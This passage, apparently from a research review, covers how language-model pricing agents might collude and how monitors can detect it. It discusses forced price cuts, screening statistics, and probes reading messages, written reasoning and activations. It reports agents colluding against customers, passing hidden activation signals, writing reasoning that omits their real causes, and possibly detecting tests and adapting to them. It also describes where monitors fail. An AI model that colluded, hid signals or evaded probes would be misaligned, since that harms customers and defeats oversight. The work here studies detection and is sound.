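Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, prove that prices can stay high even when no seller threatens punishment or fails to find its most profitable price, the two explanations economists have usually given. In their model, one seller installs a no-regret algorithm, which over time earns at least about as much as the best single price would have. A second seller then chooses its prices to maximise its own revenue against that algorithm. Prices end up at a substantial fraction of the monopoly level, even if the second seller never reacts to the first.

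A simplified case shows how this can happen. Customers will pay up to 1, production costs nothing, and the cheaper seller gets the sale. The second seller draws its price at random from a fixed distribution in every round. It charges 1 in 37% of rounds and between 0.37 and 1 in the others. For any price $p$ in that range, it charges more than $p$ with probability $0.37/p$.

The first seller now has nothing to gain by undercutting. It earns an average of 0.37 per round whether it charges 0.50 and sells 74% of the time or charges just below 1 and sells 37% of the time. A slight adjustment to the odds makes the highest price the best one, so the algorithm learns to charge nearly 1. The second seller then makes the sale in the other 63% of rounds, at an average price of 0.58, and also earns 0.37 per round. Customers pay 0.74 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to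 zero.

The second seller could earn more for a while by always charging 0.98, but the first seller's algorithm would learn to undercut that price, and the high prices would end. Neither seller has threatened the other, and the random pricing is profitable because the first seller keeps learning.

The theorems guarantee only a small fraction of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues add numerical evidence that the fraction is at least 2/e (about 0.74), as in the simplified case. They conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to include strategies without threats.

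There is no retaliation in such a market, so a monitor that sees only prices would see one seller whose prices jump around and another pricing near the top of the range. That looks more like confusion than a cartel. So the lack of matched price cuts doesn't show that customers are paying a competitive price.

The hindsight audit would detect the problem only if it covered both sellers. The first seller passes if its algorithm keeps calibrated regret low. The second fails badly because it earned 0.37 per round, when pricing slightly below its rival's price of nearly 1 would have earned almost 1. An authority that audited only the larger firm could clear that firm and miss the high prices.

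### Testing instead of watching

The methods so far rely on what sellers happen to do. A monitor that can intervene can force a price cut instead of waiting for one, or change the currency unit to test whether an agent is following a fixed rule.

Language-model agents are unusually easy to test in this way because their memory is text. A tester who has an agent's instructions, history and notes can edit the history so that the rival appears to have cut its price from 1.81 to 1.63, then ask the agent for its next price. Repeating the request several times averages out the randomness in the agent's answers. The tester needs only one seller's agent and can run the test without the rival's knowledge. The tester can run a currency test just as easily, by multiplying every amount in the text by ten and checking whether the agent's price rises tenfold.

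Who can do this depends on access:

| Monitor | What it can see | Forced price cut | Change of currency unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model, and whatever customer records its contracts let it read | In simulated markets, even before release | In simulated markets | It doesn't know the real market |
| Deploying firm | Its own agent, prompt, costs and sales, and rivals' posted prices | On a copy of its agent, or by cutting its own price | On a copy of its agent | It profits from high prices |
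| Marketplace | Prices, sales and timing for all sellers on its site | By paying for a discount on one seller's product | Only if a seller hands over its agent | It doesn't know sellers' costs |
| Authority | Posted prices, and internal records if the law lets it demand them | On a copy, if it can obtain one | On a copy, if it can obtain one | It may get access only after opening a case |

A firm that cuts its own price learns how its rivals respond, not how its own agent would respond to a cut. Even if rivals match it, a 10% cut from 1.81 costs the firm only about a quarter of one round's Nash profit. If nobody can copy an agent, Tran and Yu suggest testing it in a replica of its market or comparing forced cuts across similar markets, although the results would be less precise.

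Firms have some reason to run these tests on themselves. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." They also cite a law firm that advises clients not to disclose anything publicly about their pricing algorithms, because regulators could treat the disclosure as a signal to competitors. This silence makes it harder for outsiders to find out which sellers use an agent.

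An authority could do much more if it had the pricing programs themselves. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) studies programs that have stopped learning and always respond to the same situation in the same way. The authority could map how each situation leads to the next and look for paths that pass through a punishment before returning to the old price, without knowing anything about demand. Such mapping is feasible for two Q-learning programs with 225 possible situations. A language-model agent that reads 100 rounds of prices and its own notes has too many possible situations to map, so a tester can only sample some of them.

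Passing a sample of tests doesn't prove that an agent is harmless. Hartline and colleagues point out that an agent may meet situations in the real market that no tester thought of, and that a firm could hide collusion from the test, much as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests. *Faithful yet Collusive* warns that an agent may also adapt by itself once it detects a probe. A forced price cut in a live market is harder to recognise as a test, because it looks like any other price cut.

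### How many flags would be right?

Collusion may be rare, and then even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an authority watches 10,000 markets, of which 1% are collusive. Its screen catches 90% of the collusive markets and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

| | Markets | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Collusive | 100 | 90 |
| Not collusive | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

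Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. Catching every collusive market would raise that share to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%. If a screen like the ones for bid-rigging correctly classified nine in ten collusive markets and nine in ten innocent ones, it would flag 990 innocent markets, and only 8% of its flags would be correct.

Nobody knows what share of the markets where language-model agents set prices is collusive. If it were 10% instead of 1%, two-thirds of the markets that the original screen flags would be collusive. An authority could raise the share among the markets it screens by choosing only those where it knows that several sellers use agents.

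A monitor could also require two signatures of collusion before flagging a market. If a second screen were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, both would flag 81 collusive markets and about 25 innocent ones, so 77% of the flags would be right. But two price screens are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Two sellers that always charge twice their cost have high, rigid and identical prices, all for the same innocent reason, so a second price screen would mostly flag the same markets.

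A forced price cut is a better second step because it can distinguish a fixed markup from a price that rivals defend. Forcing cuts in 10,000 markets would be impractical, but an authority might be able to do it in 585 markets chosen by a screen. It should wait for the results of those tests before it accuses anyone.

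## What do messages, written reasoning and internal activations add?

A forced price cut can show whether a rival defends a high price, but not whether the sellers agreed on that price or why an agent chose it. Any messages that language-model agents send their rivals, the reasoning they usually write out before they act, and their models' activations might show this. Activations are numbers the model computes, which researchers can store and analyse.

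### Messages to rivals

The operator of the chat or e-mail system can read the messages, and so can the firms that send and receive them. An authority may be able to demand them once it has opened a case. Messages are the most useful evidence in court because they can contain an agreement, but they are weaker evidence of harm. In the double auctions, letting sellers chat clearly raised their asking prices, but the effect on the prices buyers paid was uncertain.

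Open agreements are easy to find because a proposal only works if the rival understands it, and a monitor can usually understand it too. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, using recordings from Shi, Zhang and Yang's joint task, in which two agents broke the rules by approving each other's work. A classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of 0.89.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen colluding case scores above a randomly chosen innocent one. Suppose a monitor gives two colluding pairs scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two innocent pairs 0.7 and 0.2. The colluding pair scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But a monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and one that ranks cases well can still raise many false alarms. Some studies therefore also report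 the share of colluding cases a monitor catches when it wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones.

Tacit collusion leaves no messages for a monitor to read. The GPT-4 agents in the standard pricing game, for example, sent each other none. A monitor can also miss an explicit agreement if it reads the wrong channel. In committee experiments by Mohsin and Rahman, colluding members had a private chat as well as the public discussion. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a word-counting classifier caught 20% of attempts to collude when it read the public discussion, and 49% when it read the private messages and the agents' instructions instead.

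### The reasoning an agent writes down

The firm that deploys an agent and the company that runs the model can usually read the agent's reasoning, but rivals can't. The reasoning can show that an agent considered how a rival would respond, which prices alone can't, but it is weaker evidence of what the agent will do. Fish and colleagues changed GPT-4's prices by rewriting its plans, so the text can affect behavior, but Tran and Yu found open models that wrote about price wars and never started one. *Faithful yet Collusive* cites work by Chen and co-authors (2025) in which reasoning models that used a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

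That study also measured how well pricing agents describe their own behaviour. It ran nine language models in the standard game with two and three sellers, and compared two maps of each agent's decisions:

1. The agent wrote out its reasoning before setting each price, for 300 rounds.
2. With two sellers, another language model turned the reasoning into a map of claimed causes, such as "my rival's price affects mine".
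3. Statistical tests on the market data produced a second map, of which past figures helped to predict which later ones.
4. The overlap between the maps measured whether the agent had described the causes of its behaviour correctly.

A separate measure compared the intent that the agent expressed, competitive or cooperative, with how it actually priced.

The most collusive model reported its cooperative intent accurately but described the causes of its prices badly. GPT-5 described the causes best in markets with three sellers, but it kept prices above the Nash level whether there were two sellers or three. An accurate explanation of prices is therefore not evidence that a model prices competitively.

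GPT-5's perfect match is less impressive than it sounds. The maps show only which seller pays attention to which, so with three sellers there are just six possible links. A claimed link counts if an agent mentions that rival in at least 5 of 300 rounds. An agent that mentions both rivals that often will match perfectly if all the prices help to predict one another.

The claim in the paper's subtitle that monitoring written reasoning "cannot detect" collusion goes further than these results. If the most collusive model stated its cooperative intent accurately, a monitor looking for such statements could have flagged it. The flag would be hard to interpret, though, because an agent that writes "stay near the competitor's price and avoid a price war" may be describing its plan truthfully, but a cautious competitor could write the same sentence. The paper's more modest conclusion, that such monitoring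 is not enough on its own, is well supported.

Agents' written reasoning sometimes shows no sign of collusion. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, reran the joint task with a Qwen3 model. At least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds, but Claude Sonnet 5, as judge, found collusive reasoning in the agents' written justifications in only 2 of those rounds. This is consistent with the 0.89 for word counting, which came from other recordings in which agents discussed the collusion openly. Rose and colleagues add that some of their agents may have judged the work badly rather than colluded.

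### How an activation probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers. These are its activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on them. To build one for collusion, a researcher does the following:

1. Run groups of agents in which some members collude and others are honest.
2. Record each agent's activations at the end of its message, from layers near the middle of the model.
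3. Fit a weight for every number in the list, so that the weighted sum is high for colluders and low for honest agents.
4. Apply the same weights to new agents.

Agent $i$'s score is

$$s_i = \sum_k w_k z_{i,k}$$

where $z_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th activation, rescaled so that all activations have a comparable spread, and $w_k$ is its weight. The monitor then combines the agents' scores into one for the group. It can take the highest score, for example, or subtract the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest, which suits a group of four with two colluders.

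Only someone with access to the running model can read activations. Rose and colleagues list three groups that could do so: companies that run their own agents on open models, safety evaluators with special access, and providers such as OpenAI, which could monitor their own closed models. A shop that rents a closed model can't read its own agent's activations, let alone its rival's. In a real market, a monitor that compares two sellers' activations would probably need both sellers to use the same provider.

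### High scores for colluders who had instructions

Rose and colleagues released their study in April 2026 and later revised it. Their benchmark, NARCBench, starts with 50 committee decisions, each run once with colluders and once without. Four agents discuss two options and vote. In the runs with colluders, two of the agents have secret instructions to push the worse option. On one hospital committee, they must get a liver for a patient favoured by a major donor, although another patient has the stronger medical case.

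The researchers trained probes on the committees and tested them on seven tasks not used in training. Six were workplace tasks, such as reviewing code or recommending shares. The seventh was a blackjack game in which one player secretly signals the card count to a partner through ordinary table talk. The table shows the AUROC for the best of five ways of scoring a group and, for blackjack, the worst as well.

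| Model | Committees, best | Workplace tasks, best | Blackjack, best | Blackjack, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-20b (three workplace tasks) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The blackjack scores of 0.99 to 1.00 are the study's main result because language models given only the table talk and no examples could not tell colluding games from honest ones. Even with examples, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding games.

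These scores are for the best method on each model, but a monitor would have to pick a method before knowing which one works. The method that scored 0.99 for gpt-oss-20b in blackjack scored 0.48 for Qwen3-32B on the workplace tasks. There were only 20 honest games per model, so a single false alarm would mean a 5% false-alarm rate. On the workplace tasks, the best method caught 38% of collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate.

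For spontaneous collusion, the larger problem is that every colluder in the benchmark had been told to collude, and the instruction was still in its input when Rose and colleagues recorded its activations. A probe could score well by detecting the instruction. They made the last part of the input identical for all agents. They also trained a control probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. But no honest agent had the instruction, so this control doesn't test whether the main probe relied on it.

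### A detector for hidden signals in auctions

Some systems let one model pass its activations directly to another, which is faster than writing text and leaves nothing in the transcript. In August 2026, Kaur, Chari and colleagues built a detector for this channel (*Beyond the Transcript*) and tested it in simulated auctions where the highest bidder wins.

The detector learns only from ordinary communication. It first checks whether a hidden message looks unusual. It then compares the receiver's likely bids with those in a matched run, preferably one in which the message never arrived. Finally, it looks for internal features that are rare in ordinary messages.

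| Test | What counted as collusion | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents from the same model family | Cartel intent in public text, or a hidden signal | 0.993 on average |
| Two agents from different families | The same | 0.854 on average |
| 25 to 100 bidders, all using one small model | A hidden signal only | 0.917 to 1.000 |

The averages for pairs don't isolate how well the detector finds hidden signals. The tests with many bidders do, but they are small. The lowest score, 0.917, comes from a 25-bidder auction with three cartel members and is based on two groups of four observations.

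In those larger auctions, the comparison of bids had an AUROC of 1.00 on its own, while the check for unusual messages scored 0.50 to 0.67. The comparison is strong evidence because it can show that a private signal lowered a bid. But the monitor must be able to replay the same decision without the signal, which a platform that hosts the agents could do but an authority with only the records could not.

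Kaur and colleagues gave the cartel members the goal of suppressing bids, prepared the hidden signal themselves, and told the receiving agent to work out the strategy behind it, so this was not spontaneous collusion either.

### Does a probe detect the decision or the instruction?

Mohsin and Rahman built a benchmark to separate detecting collusion from detecting the secret instruction. They reused the 50 committee scenarios and added agents that received the same instruction and private invitation, along with a note saying they had decided to refuse. A monitor should score these agents low if it detects collusion, but it will score them high if it detects the instruction.

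A probe trained using Rose and colleagues' published method did not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A reconstruction of another published detector, AcMAS, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Both methods had looked accurate because only colluders receive an instruction in the usual tests.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe that had refusers among its innocent examples. It separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. When they removed the instruction and the private messages from the agents' input and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. The unfamiliar input could explain part of the fall, but the probe also flagged 59% of the groups whose members had the instruction but never acted on it, which suggests that it relied on the instruction.

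The critique describes two other pitfalls. One is scoring a discussion after the vote, when the outcome reveals which groups colluded. A rule that flags any group with a vote for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote and found nothing before it. Language models that judged the transcripts had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. Mohsin and Rahman say that NARCBench's committee tests have this flaw. However, Rose and colleagues write in their revised paper that they took committee activations from the three discussion rounds before the vote, so the objection may no longer apply to those tests. They used the final round for the other tasks.

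Comparisons between probes and monitors that read text can also mislead when the two have access to different information. In 57% of the attempts that Mohsin and Rahman studied, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. The best monitor they could build from members' public positions caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 86% for their stronger probe. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that the text monitors were bad at reading, because the public discussion contained little evidence and the probe had indirect access to the secret instruction.

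### What survived the critique

To look for the decision to collude, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same instruction to collude and told them they could choose whether to follow it. They then trained a new probe to distinguish the agents that joined from those that refused. Because both groups had received the instruction, the probe could not tell them apart by detecting it.

| AUROC, except in the last row | Stronger probe | Free-choice probe |
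|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choice: joiners against refusers | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Collusive goal trained into the model | 0.995 | 0.928 |
| Attempts caught at 1% false alarms | 86% | 19–45%, depending on the innocent examples used |

The free-choice probe shows that activations hold some information about the decision, but it is a weak monitor. Even at 45%, if one group in a hundred colluded, only about 31% of the probe's alarms would be correct.

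The fourth row comes from a test with no collusion instruction. Mohsin and Rahman trained one copy of the model on replies by colluders and another on replies by honest agents, then gave both the same honest prompt. The stronger probe distinguished the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, and with an AUROC of 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public.

A probe can respond to a goal that appears in no prompt, though this goal came from examples of instructed collusion. The probe may also have detected traces of how those examples were written. At alarm thresholds set in advance, the stronger probe flagged 21% of the groups with the honestly trained copy. The free-choice probe flagged none of those groups, but it flagged only 14% of the colluding ones.

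Mohsin and Rahman suggest that probes mostly detect an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused. Their evidence is that removing the probe's pattern from colluders' activations as the agents wrote lowered the share of successful attempts from 41% to 26%, while removing a random pattern had no such effect. But adding the pattern to agents that refused did not make them collude, so the pattern alone isn't enough to cause collusion.

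### What this means for spontaneous collusion

When agents collude spontaneously, there is no instruction for a probe to detect. In the standard pricing game, two sellers have the same innocent prompt whether their prices end up high or low. None of these three studies tested a monitor in that game. The nearest evidence comes from the joint task, where nobody told the agents to collude. In the rerun by Rose and colleagues, three of the five methods were no better than guessing, and the best reached 0.73. On the recordings Mohsin and Rahman used, their probe scored 0.50, far below the word-counting classifier.

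A probe for spontaneous price collusion would need training examples in which the instructions are the same and only the behaviour differs. Responses to forced price cuts would give better labels than price levels. Two of Tran and Yu's trained models charged 2.00 but only one defended that price, which makes them a natural test case. But the two were trained differently, so a probe might detect traces of the training rather than the defence of the price.

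An agent may also have no collusive goal for a probe to find. The model that defended its price had learned to do so only for the next round's profit. For now, a high probe score is a reason to force a price cut and see how the agent responds, but the test is still worth running when the score is low.
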